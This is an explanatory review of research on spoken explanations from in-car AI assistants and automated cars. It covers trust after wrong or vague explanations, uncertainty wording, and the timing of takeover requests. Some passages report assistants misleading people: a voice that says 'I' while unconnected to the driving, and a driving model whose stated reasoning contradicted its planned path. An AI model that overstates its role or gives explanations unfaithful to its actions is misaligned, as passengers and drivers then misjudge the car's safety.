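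*Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, concludes from a simulator experiment that static alerts, or a single fixed response to a failure, do not help people enough in judging when to trust the car. The author then worked with participants to develop guidelines for better communication. A final simulator experiment compared communication based on these guidelines with static responses and with standard AI replies.

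Including the standard AI replies helps show whether the guidelines themselves benefit passengers. If the designed communication did better than the static responses but no better than the standard AI, the benefit would come from having a responsive system. If it did better than both, the guidelines would be worth following.

Small samples also make it hard to detect the language model's contribution. In the invented example, the model adds only 0.1 points to the effect of a script. If the difference between each person's two ratings typically varies by about 1 point, an experiment would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that addition. About 50 would be enough to detect the 0.4-point effect of hearing a voice. Luo and colleagues had 19 people at most, so even with a perfect design they could have learned little about whether GPT-4 was better than a script.

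Novelty could also inflate the results. Most people still find a car that answers questions unusual, so the trust measured after a first ride may mostly reflect how impressed they are. Trust in adaptive cruise control took several drives to settle, and an experiment on generated explanations might need as many to show whether the gain in trust lasts, or whether passengers start to ignore the voice once they know what the car usually does.

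### Telling people what is speaking

Knowing that a language model wrote an explanation may also affect passengers' trust, regardless of what the explanation says. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent facts may doubt its explanation of why the car braked, while someone who uses one every day may believe it too readily. *How LLM-Awareness and Explanation Format Shape Driver Experience During AV Anomalies* (2025) treats drivers' awareness that a language model is involved as a separate factor from the explanation's format. An experiment can isolate this factor by giving two groups the same explanation and telling only one group that a language model wrote it.

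Passengers may know that a language model wrote an explanation without knowing whether the model has any connection to the driving. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, argues that knowing about this connection matters more than researchers have recognised. Talking assistants in cars are usually separate from the driving system, but many designers present them as the voice of the car. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already sell cars with virtual characters, although these mostly handle functions such as entertainment. Hardin writes that nobody has studied how people react when they learn that the assistant isn't driving.

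Giving the driving system and the entertainment system different voices may not make it clear that they are separate. Hardin cites an experiment that found no significant difference in trust between using a separate agent for each system and using a single agent for both. He concludes that an assistant should describe its own abilities and limits more honestly.

Many experiments on in-car assistants cannot address this problem because an experimenter secretly plays the assistant, a method called Wizard of Oz. The experimenter usually knows what the simulated car is about to do and why, so participants talk to an assistant with better information than a separate language model would have. Their trust may be justified, but it would be misplaced in an assistant that has no driving data, such as the one in Waymo's taxis.

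Hardin proposes an experiment with three kinds of assistant: one unconnected to the driving system, one partly connected and one built into it. During the drive, the researchers would tell only some participants how closely the assistant was connected. They would measure trust and perceived risk in both groups before and after this point. The uninformed group would show how much trust changes during a drive without being told, a comparison that *What's Happening* lacked.

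If participants trusted the assistant less after learning that it was not connected to the driving system, some of their earlier trust must have rested on the false belief that it was. A company that cared only about trust scores would have a reason not to tell passengers. But the lower score would be better, because passengers would no longer mistake the assistant's guesses for reports from the driving system.

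## What happens to trust when the explanation is wrong or claims too much?

A passenger who mistakes an assistant's guess for a report from the driving system may never find out, as long as the guesses sound right. What happens when an explanation is wrong depends on how well the car is driving and whether the passenger can notice the error. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, with a traffic light beyond it:

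- **The car drives well, but the explanation is wrong.** The car detects the pedestrian and brakes, but the voice says it is braking for a cyclist.
- **The car makes a mistake, and the explanation reveals it.** The car takes the pedestrian for a cyclist, and the voice says it is braking for a cyclist.
- **The car makes a mistake, and the explanation hides it.** The car misses the pedestrian and brakes only for the light, but the voice says it is braking for the pedestrian.

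The passenger therefore can't tell from "Braking for a cyclist" whether the car perceives the road perfectly.

### Good driving, wrong words

The online experiment in *What Did My Car Say?* tested wrong explanations while keeping the driving the same. Its 232 participants, whose average age was 23.6, watched videos of a simulated car in situations such as a child on a crossing or an object falling off the vehicle ahead. Participants saw each of nine scenes three times, with a different scripted explanation each time. A voice gave the explanation as the car acted, and the dashboard showed it as text. The car drove safely and lawfully in all but three scenes, which the researchers dropped from the analysis because its driving was imperfect.

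| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
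| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers also estimated the effects after allowing for differences between people and between scenes. A wrong reason alone lowered satisfaction by 3.24 points, confidence in the driving by 1.46 and comfort by 1.08. When the stated action was wrong too, the drops were 4.16, 2.29 and 1.85. The share of people who would rely on the car fell by about 12 percentage points with a wrong reason alone and 20 with both errors. All these effects were too large to be due to chance.

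The drop in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving was identical. But participants may have been reasoning sensibly. They could learn little about how well the car drives from a few short videos, and a car that describes a pedestrian as a cyclist may have a perception fault that will matter later. Whether this inference is right depends on what produced the explanation. If a separate commentary system made the mistake, the passenger has lost confidence in a car that deserved it. In a level 4 taxi, this could lead people to refuse safe rides.

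The size of the drop may not carry over to a real car. Participants saw the same scene with a correct explanation and two wrong ones, which made the errors stand out. Two thirds of the explanations they received were also wrong. The experiment did not test a version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

Some of the wrong statements described an action that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out, while others described something harmless, such as a wrong turn. The dangerous statements lowered satisfaction by a further 0.46 points and confidence in the driving by a further 0.45. Comfort fell by a further 0.38, which could be chance, and the share of people willing to rely on the car did not reliably change, perhaps because it was already low. This analysis compared different scenes without adjusting for how dangerous each scene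 was. Participants had less confidence in the car in dangerous scenes whatever the car said, so the scenes may account for part of the difference.

The danger of the scene had a different effect from the danger of the statement. A wrong reason reduced comfort and confidence less in scenes that participants considered more dangerous, possibly because comfort in those scenes was already lower.

After watching all 27 videos, participants' trust in self-driving cars in general had not reliably changed, but they felt less able to understand why such cars make their decisions. The errors seem to have affected their judgment of the car in the videos much more than their view of the technology.

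People can only react to errors that they notice. Anyone can notice when an explanation confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist, but *What Did My Car Say?* cites research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe them. If the car brakes for a traffic light and the explanation instead cites a pedestrian who is really there, the error is just as hard to notice. The experiment therefore shows how much trust a car maker can lose by giving implausible explanations, but it provides little evidence about unfaithful ones that sound right.

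Its explanations were scripted, but limited evidence from software testing suggests that people react similarly to a language model's errors. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), participants used generated explanations of how a program behaves at the limits of its permitted inputs. Most expected that a language model had written them, which did not in itself reduce their trust. Factual errors did reduce it, and one invented explanation led to markedly lower ratings for the example it described.

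### When the explanation exposes the car's mistakes

Engineers and staff at a remote centre want to know when a car misidentifies something because they can fix the fault or step in, but passengers can do neither. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) asked whether passengers are better off with detailed explanations that reveal such mistakes, even when the mistakes don't affect the ride. The paradox is that openness meant to reassure passengers could frighten them.

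Thirty-nine people wearing virtual reality headsets took three simulated rides in a level 4 car. A program chose which road users to mention and filled in a template, and the researchers then edited the sentences to create three versions:

- The vague version called every vehicle or bicycle a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". Its wording concealed any mistakes about what these things were.
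- The detailed version with few mistakes named each thing specifically. One of its 22 explanations was wrong, because it called a car a van.
- The detailed version with many mistakes was wrong in 12 of its 24 explanations. It called a pedestrian a cyclist, for example, and said that a green light was switched off.

The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants pressed a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards rated how they felt on seven-point scales.

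| Average | Vague | Detailed, few mistakes | Detailed, many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt equally safe with vague explanations and with detailed explanations that contained one mistake, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected them to feel safest with the vague ones. Explanations with frequent mistakes caused more anxiety and more button presses than either of the other versions. They also made passengers want to take control more, but this increase was statistically reliable only when compared with the vague version.

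The researchers found a reliable difference in perceived safety between few and many mistakes, but not between the vague version and many mistakes, and concluded that vagueness did not make people feel safer. However, the second difference was almost as large as the first, at about one point, and 39 participants could easily be too few to detect it. A more cautious conclusion is that vague explanations had no visible advantage over detailed ones that were nearly always right, and probably some advantage over detailed ones that were often wrong.

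This makes the paradox less troubling for passengers. They found vague wording comforting only in comparison with a car that seemed to misidentify half of what it mentioned, which is a good reason to worry. The vague wording also gave them less information. Five people complained that the explanations were vague, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

The researchers inserted the mistakes only into the explanations, so they did not affect the driving. Passengers therefore had much the same experience as those in *What Did My Car Say?*, and people in both experiments lost confidence in a car that drove well. One passenger wrote that they trusted the car's judgment less because it had not understood its surroundings. Others were content that it had stopped for an obstacle, even if the explanation misidentified it.

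Each version also had its own route through the simulated city, so differences between the routes could explain some of the results. Five people commented on aggressive manoeuvres in the ride with many mistakes, compared with one in the vague ride, though the car was supposed to drive the same way in both. Annoyance at the explanations may have made the driving seem more aggressive, or that route may have felt rougher.

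### When the explanation hides the mistake

No published experiment seems to have tested a car that drives badly while its explanation makes the driving sound competent. This is the most dangerous combination for a supervising driver, and it can happen. In earlier tests of a driving model, its stated reasoning often mentioned an obstacle that its planned path then ran into.

The vague ride comes closest to this. One passenger preferred its general wording because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car could call a van or a bicycle a "vehicle" without being wrong, so this passenger's trust rose because the explanations were harder to disprove. However, that is one comment out of 39, and the concealed mistakes didn't affect the driving.

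Experiments on question answering provide more evidence about hidden errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from three language models that are now outdated, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most lacked the knowledge to check the answers themselves.

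In one part of the study, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and a level of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, which is not a meaningful difference. The extra words made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, like explanation A in the earlier example of 100 driving situations.

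*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what kind of explanation helps. The study gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. The table uses the earlier measure of appropriate reliance, which is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the study's accuracy scores.

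| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People accepted more wrong answers when they saw an argument for the answer than when they saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. This is too harsh given their own figures, because acceptance of right answers rose by more than acceptance of wrong ones. Only giving arguments both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With about 200 judgments per group, though, many of these differences could be due to chance.

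A car's explanation resembles the one-sided argument because it gives a reason for what the car is doing and none against it. A passenger whose view is blocked by a van can't check that reason, much like someone who can't solve the exam problem. But a driver watching the road can check "Braking for the pedestrian" against the car's movement within a second or two. *What Did My Car Say?* also cites evidence that explanations do little to increase trust when a system performs poorly. An explanation is therefore most likely to hide a mistake before the mistake has visible effects, which is when a supervising driver most needs to know about it.

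### A voice that implies more than it knows

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. "I'm slowing down, and there's a pedestrian ahead" may accurately describe what is happening, but "I" implies that the assistant is driving. Hardin argues that this is deceptive if the assistant is separate from the driving system. He compares the assistant to a passenger who comments on the drive. Both are guessing from what they observe, but the assistant speaks with the car's authority.

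He thinks the harm could go beyond the wrong level of trust. Someone who discovers that the assistant played no part in the driving may feel betrayed, as people do when a colleague takes credit for someone else's work. He has no experiment to support this, and the reaction could be mild. Most people know that a satnav doesn't steer the car, and they don't seem to feel betrayed by it.

Hardin argues that separate voices won't solve the problem, citing the experiment by Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger mentioned earlier. ADAPT's *New Research Investigates Multi-Agent Speech Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that the experiment tested whether separate voices would help drivers decide how far to trust the driving and entertainment systems. Participants supervised a level 2 car while they read and talked to the assistants.

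Wintersberger later reported that the separate voices had not measurably improved the match between trust and ability, as judged by questionnaires, how people monitored the car and how they drove. But participants already distinguished well between the systems, he found, and based their trust mainly on how they thought the car was driving. The separate voices may have made no difference because participants were seldom confused about the systems in the first place.

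That weakens the experiment as support for Hardin's conclusion, but it doesn't contradict his main concern. It is much harder to tell whether a voice that explains the braking has any information about the braking than to tell the driving apart from the music, which is easy, and the experiment did not test this harder judgment.

### Stating limits

If the assistant gives the honest description of limits that Hardin recommends only once, at the start of the ride, passengers might forget it, as the drivers with adaptive cruise control tended to forget limitations they never encountered. The assistant could instead include the limit in its answer, for example, "I don't have data on why the car braked, but someone is on the crossing." This adds a few words and prevents the passenger from treating the pedestrian as proof of what the car detected. Nobody seems to have tested whether passengers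 understand such a sentence or soon stop listening to it.

*What Did My Car Say?* suggests a different kind of notice, with separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that a rider knows the car can still drive well if the explanation fails. The researchers warn that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. If a VLA describes a speed bump that isn't there, the same fault may be slowing the car, in which case an indicator showing that the driving is fine would be wrong.

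Connecting the assistant to the driving system would remove the need for some of these disclaimers. But Hardin points out that if information flows both ways, a passenger who complains that the car is too cautious might cause it to drive more aggressively.

### Expressing uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the language model sounded by beginning explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording for all three models, even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to how likely the model was to be right.

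The researchers then simulated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The wording would be "not sure" below one threshold, "somewhat sure" between that and a higher threshold, and "sure" above the higher one. For the simulation, they selected the existing ratings of explanations whose wording already fit this rule, and did not show matched explanations to a new group. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the true accuracy of the answers, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

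Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these did not become more accurate. Even when participants learned that an answer was doubtful, most didn't have a better one. A level 2 driver who hears that the car is unsure about something ahead can look at the road and brake. A taxi passenger doesn't have that option, so the same warning might only cause the anxiety that Omeiza and colleagues observed.

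There is also some evidence from driving. Omeiza and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunze and others in which a heartbeat animation showed how uncertain the car was, which helped the people overseeing it calibrate their trust. This shows that people can use information about uncertainty in a car, although the experiment presented it as a picture rather than a sentence.

It is difficult to report the right level of confidence. People believe the wording whether or not it is justified, so "I am sure" from an overconfident model would do damage. Hardin notes that an assistant outside the driving system has no access to that system's confidence. It could report only how sure it is of its own guess. Even a narrator with access to the car's data might report the wrong kind of confidence. A driving system could be 95% certain that there is a pedestrian ahead and still plan a path that doesn't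 stop in time. The driver needs to know how likely the car is to handle the situation, which a confident statement about the pedestrian does not provide.

### Saying less

Leaving out a claim that an assistant can't support is easier to defend than making the claim too vague to check. A car's controls show when it is braking, so the assistant should rarely get the action wrong. The reason is much harder to establish, and in *What Did My Car Say?* a wrong reason was enough to lower confidence in the driving. Saying only "Braking" would avoid that error, but drivers in the 2015 experiment accepted a car less when it announced its actions without reasons.

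For a narrator, "Braking. Pedestrian ahead." may be a better compromise, since it tells the driver what the car has detected without claiming that this is why the car is braking. Some listeners will still infer that reason, so the shorter wording makes a false impression less likely but doesn't prevent it.

Calling everything a "vehicle" or a "road user" leaves out the detail that a passenger could check. In the vague ride, the wording was the same whether or not the car had identified something correctly, so it couldn't help passengers judge when to worry. General words would be honest if the car used them only to signal uncertainty. For example, a car that normally says "cyclist" or "pedestrian" could say "something on the crossing" when it was unsure.

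## Do explanations make takeovers safer?

A message such as "something on the crossing" may accurately reflect the car's uncertainty, but a level 3 driver who has to take the wheel needs to know more, and quickly. However, a fuller explanation takes longer to hear and could use up the seconds the driver needs to act.

A faster takeover isn't always safer. Takeover time is how soon the driver resumes control, and takeover quality is how stable and safe the driving is afterwards. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) points out that a driver can take over quickly by braking hard, which leaves the vehicles behind less time to respond. Trust is also separate from takeover performance, because a driver may like an explanation that doesn't change their driving or makes it worse.

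### The takeover, second by second

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its driver plays a game on a tablet. Roadworks have closed the right-hand lane, and the car issues a takeover request 194 metres from the barrier, which gives the driver seven seconds before the car would reach it.

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites research on how long the steps of a takeover last when drivers have enough time. The times below are measured from the takeover request, and the last column is an assessment of what an explanation could do at each step.

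| Step | Done after about | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Under a second, if the signal is clear | Nothing that a beep or vibration can't do sooner |
| Look at the road | 3–4 seconds | Tell the driver where to look, or keep their eyes on a display |
| Put hands and feet in place and confirm | 7–8 seconds | Very little, and the driver may wait for the end of the sentence |
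| Glance at the mirrors and instruments | 12–15 seconds | Help the driver choose between braking and changing lanes |
| Drive stably | 40 seconds | Distract the driver during the manoeuvre, or teach them something once it is over |

The driver in the example doesn't have 15 seconds and will probably act before completing the checks. Wiehr and colleagues describe a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted after 3.0. They also describe an experiment in which drivers with five seconds reacted and decided faster than drivers with seven, but took over less well. Under time pressure, people seem to spend less time understanding the situation, which is the step an explanation is supposed to speed up.

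Takeover times also vary widely around the average, depending on the person and the situation. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a collection of 520 takeover times that ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. A message that reaches one driver in time to help may come too late for another who is already steering.

In a real car, the driver should not be the only protection against a crash. UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3 and meant for motorways and similar roads. According to the text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the takeover request must not endanger anyone. If the driver doesn't resume control, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or beside the road. The system must also be able to stop before reaching a stationary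 vehicle or a blocked section of its lane, from any speed at which it may operate.

A car that met these requirements would stop before the barrier even if the driver kept playing, but in the simulator experiment by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, the car would have hit the obstacle unless the driver acted. Experiments of this kind may therefore exaggerate the danger of taking over a few seconds late. Even so, a car that stops on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

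Few drivers can try level 3 systems at present. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that some manufacturers have paused theirs because of low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Most of the evidence about takeovers therefore comes from simulators.

### Seventeen words in seven seconds

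At 150 words a minute, a voice says 2.5 words a second. Seven seconds is a common allowance in takeover experiments, and it holds about 17 words. These three messages are invented:

| Message | Words | Time to say it | Distance travelled at 100 km/h | Time left out of 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over." | 2 | 0.8 s | 22 m | 6.2 s |
| "Take over. Right lane closed." | 5 | 2.0 s | 56 m | 5.0 s |
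| "Please take over because the right lane is closed ahead and the car cannot merge in traffic." | 17 | 6.8 s | 189 m | 0.2 s |

The longest message is clear and polite, but it ends when the car is about five metres from the barrier. A driver could start to act before it ends, but the rest of the message would then only distract them.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests how much time drivers need after taking control. In it, 57 people took over in nine simulated situations where they had to drive around a collision ahead. Each request to take over came seven seconds before impact. Safety and comfort were best when five to six seconds remained before impact after the driver had taken control.

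Everyone had seven seconds, so the people who did best were those who took control within one or two. Some may have been more alert or more skilled, so the result doesn't prove that every driver needs five seconds. If five seconds is roughly right, though, the driver can hear only three to five words before they should be in control. Liang and colleagues write that Mercedes-Benz allows drivers ten seconds, which by the same calculation leaves time for about ten to twelve words.

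In the same experiment, drivers in denser traffic felt they had less time, braked harder and came closer to a collision. A driver who meets a lane closure in heavy traffic has more to understand than on an empty road, and less time to listen to an explanation.

Drivers can understand a picture faster than a sentence, but a driver who is looking at a tablet may miss it. In *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, an experiment with 18 drivers, a symbol combined with speech was hard to notice but the easiest request to understand. Vibration combined with speech alerted distracted drivers effectively. The best signal for getting attention may therefore differ from the best one for explaining, and a car can use both.

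### Explaining before the request

The word limit matters much less if the car can predict when the driver will need to take over. Wiehr and colleagues, at Saarland University and the German research centre DFKI, tested this with 23 people aged 21 to 29. Participants played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone and another vehicle nearby behaved dangerously or strangely. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep signalled them to take over.

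Each person experienced four versions. In one, they heard only the beep. In another, an explanation followed the beep. In the other two, a voice warned them 15 seconds before the beep that a request was coming, and in one of these it also gave the explanation. Researchers scripted all the messages.

| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Felt time pressure (20-point scale) |
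|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance warning, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance warning with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen of the 23 people ranked the advance warning with an explanation first, and nobody ranked the beep alone first. The ranks suggest that drivers mostly wanted the advance warning rather than the explanation. Adding the explanation to the advance warning improved its average rank by only 0.17, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding it to the beep didn't reliably improve the rank either, after correction for the number of comparisons.

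The figures for time pressure are even less favourable to the explanation. People felt least hurried when they heard only the advance warning, and about twice as hurried when the warning came with an explanation. The researchers report a reliable difference among the four versions, but they don't report a test comparing these two.

The explanations' length is a likely cause. One explanation began "Be alert to the erratic red car ahead", then described the car's lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone. The researchers' English version has 35 words, which take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Participants heard it in German, which probably took about as long. When the explanation followed the beep, it would have ended about one second before the participant had to be in control.

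One participant knew from the beep that they should take over, but said "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Eight people said the advance warning with an explanation took too long or contained too much information. The researchers suggest that drivers might also try to check the explanation, by looking for the red car and counting its lane changes, when they should be preparing to steer.

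Trust did not differ reliably between the four versions. The study had 23 participants, who each did one takeover per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed their university. They did not report takeover times or how well people drove, so the study shows which requests people liked but not which made them safer.

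Wiehr and colleagues do cite earlier experiments that measured behaviour. In one, a sound before the takeover request led people to look at the road more before the handover and put aside their other task sooner. In another, drivers who received an early explanation of the right manoeuvre responded faster and kept further from obstacles. That explanation told drivers what to do next, which is more immediately useful than being told about another driver's medical condition.

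A car can't always give 30 seconds' notice. At 100 km/h, it travels more than 800 metres in that time, which is further than its cameras are likely to see well. A map or a report from another vehicle might warn it that early about roadworks or a dangerous driver ahead, but not about a nearby driver who is about to swerve. The takeovers that leave the most time for an explanation therefore tend to be the least dangerous.

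### Explaining during the takeover

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust*, a 64-person simulator study published as a dataset in August 2026. It compares a basic display with an explanatory one in planned and unplanned level 3 takeovers.

The explanatory display did not reliably shorten takeover time in either kind of takeover. It did make the driving afterwards steadier, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed. Trust and perceived safety were also higher before, during and after the takeover, by more than 1.4 times the typical spread of people's answers, which is a very large difference for this kind of research.

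The display didn't improve takeover time, and a study that measured only trust would have missed its effect on steering. The results are hard to apply because the dataset's description doesn't say what the explanatory display showed, so a designer can't tell whether to copy its words, its pictures or its timing. If it gave people information before the takeover request, they may have been ready sooner, and the benefit would come from the early notice, as in the Saarland experiment.

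The researchers suggest that the display may have helped by calibrating trust, but trust rose in every phase, which doesn't show that it matched the car's ability any better. Steadier steering is also only one part of safety, because a driver who fails to leave a closed lane can steer smoothly and still be in danger.

*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. It tested takeover requests that used icons, patterns of vibration, or both. Each request was either a plain alert or an alert with added information or an instruction. When drivers received icons and vibration together, they reacted fastest to the plain alert but then manoeuvred most abruptly. With added information, they reacted more slowly at first, but their average peak acceleration was the lowest.

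In both experiments, information improved people's driving but did not make them react faster. This may be because drivers who know what the problem is can choose a manoeuvre before they start it, while drivers who have only heard an alarm act first and correct themselves afterwards. If so, a slower first reaction would be worthwhile, provided the driver has enough time.

The form of the message can cancel the advantage. In the same experiment, drivers took much longer to act on an instruction when it came through vibration alone than when they could also see an icon. The vibration patterns were new to them, and decoding an unfamiliar pattern while taking over a car is difficult.

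Liang and colleagues offer a way to think about these mixed effects. They analysed 466 simulated takeovers in terms of drivers' situation awareness and spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds what the situation demands. Drivers with more situation awareness responded sooner, but spare capacity mattered more overall for the quality of the takeover.

An explanation may raise a driver's awareness but also use up some of their spare mental capacity. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* found signs of both among the 340 people who watched its driving videos. Explanations improved their situation awareness. People who were told what the car had perceived and what that meant reported the highest trust, but also a higher mental workload. They were not controlling a car, so the workload could not affect their driving, but it might cause a driver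 at 100 km/h to miss a mirror check.

The content of an explanation also matters. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions*, compared telling drivers what the car would do next, why it was requesting a takeover, or both. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, drivers found the system easier to use and more useful when they were told what the car would do, with or without the reason. That paper mentions no such gain from giving the reason alone.

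This differs from the 2015 experiment described earlier, in which drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason. Those drivers could feel what the car was doing, but a driver taking over needs to know whether the car will keep steering, slow down or stop helping altogether. Explanations that drivers rate as easy and useful may lead to better takeovers, but these ratings don't measure how well drivers take over.

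### Wrong information slows drivers down

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested the effect of giving people some false information. Thirty people, with an average age of 25, rode in a simulated level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that spoke scripted messages. Half of them heard only accurate information, while the other half heard messages in which one in three pieces of information was wrong.

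Everyone took two drives of about seven minutes. In the first, the robot said what was happening or what the driver should do, and then why. In the second, it gave the reason only if the driver said "more information".

Accuracy made the clearest difference. Drivers took over after 1.54 seconds on average when the robot was always accurate and after 2.45 seconds when it was not. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. The researchers think that drivers who had heard false information spent longer checking the road themselves before acting.

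Giving the reason at once, or only on request, made no difference to takeover time. But the researchers measured that time from when the robot finished saying "please take over", so it excludes anything the robot said before that. If the reason came after those words, drivers with an accurate robot would have heard about four words of it before they took control. This suggests that a spoken request should give the instruction first and the reason second, so that a driver who already understands can act without waiting.

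The effects on driving were small. With the unreliable robot, drivers' top speed after the takeover was about 90 km/h when they had heard the reasons at once, and about 85 km/h when they had not. The researchers consider the higher speed riskier and suggest that the explanations made people overconfident. Practice could also explain the difference, because the drive with full explanations always came first. Neither accuracy nor the kind of robot reliably affected steering.

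A finding about obedience needs even more caution because drivers, who were free to ignore the takeover requests, ignored only nine of 240. Drivers with the unreliable robot obeyed less often than drivers with the accurate one when the robot gave reasons only on request, but equally often when it gave its reasons at once. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept people from adjusting their trust to a robot that was often wrong.

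But the requests were justified, for example by fog or construction, even when a detail was false, so a driver who took over anyway made the right choice. Obeying a takeover request also means trusting the warning but not the car's ability to carry on, so it is an odd measure of trust in automation. By the second drive, people had also already spent seven minutes with a robot that made mistakes. Neither the robot's accuracy nor its way of explaining made a reliable difference to scores on the trust questionnaire.

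Drivers who could ask for the reason didn't do so consistently. Nine of the 30 never asked, and only three asked in more than four of the events. Some said that asking under time pressure could be dangerous. Drivers also reported more effort with the robot that waited to be asked, and 18 of the 30 preferred the one that explained at once. Every version of the experiment gave drivers some information, so the results can't show whether either kind of message was better than a beep.

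### What driving assessors wanted to know

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how experts handle takeovers on real roads. Their eight participants were professional assessors from the Dutch driving-test organisation, who train new examiners. Each sat behind a partition in the back of a car, with a copy of the steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. A hidden professional driver imitated a level 3 system in traffic jams while the assessors thought aloud.

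The eight participants received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. Each request consisted of a coloured screen and a sound. They also took over 43 times without a request, sometimes because the imitated system left such a large gap that it held up other drivers.

The takeover requests came without a reason, and the assessors kept looking for one. "During a takeover moment then you also quickly look for the cause", one said. Another was surprised by a request when little seemed to be happening and guessed that the system had reacted to a motorcyclist. A third could see nothing wrong and decided the traffic lights were the cause.

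The experimenters could issue takeover requests at random, so some had no cause for the assessors to find. This probably made the assessors more puzzled than they would be in a real car. But a real request can also have an invisible cause, such as a failing sensor or the edge of the area where the system may operate, and a driver who doesn't know this may waste time searching the road for a danger. A short message such as "Take over. Sensor fault." would end the search.

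The assessors first checked all round the car. They said they looked in their mirrors at once to see how much space they had. An explanation that names one hazard might help them choose where to go, or it might draw their eyes to that hazard before they had looked at anything else. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to normal levels of attention to the road ahead.

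The study is good, though limited, evidence that these experts wanted reasons. The researchers asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for human requirements during transitions, and it drew the themes from the transcripts. The researchers checked the quotations against the recordings and repeated the analysis with three other models. One of them also had a theme about understanding the reason for a request, another had a broader theme about transparency, and the third had neither. None of the experts actually drove, so the study can't show whether a reason would have improved their takeovers.

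### Explaining after the takeover

A car can give its longest explanation of a takeover request after the takeover, when the driver no longer has to act on it. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and others, 40 people experienced three takeovers in a simulator. The cause was more obvious in some takeovers than in others. Half the participants received an explanation of each request after the takeover.

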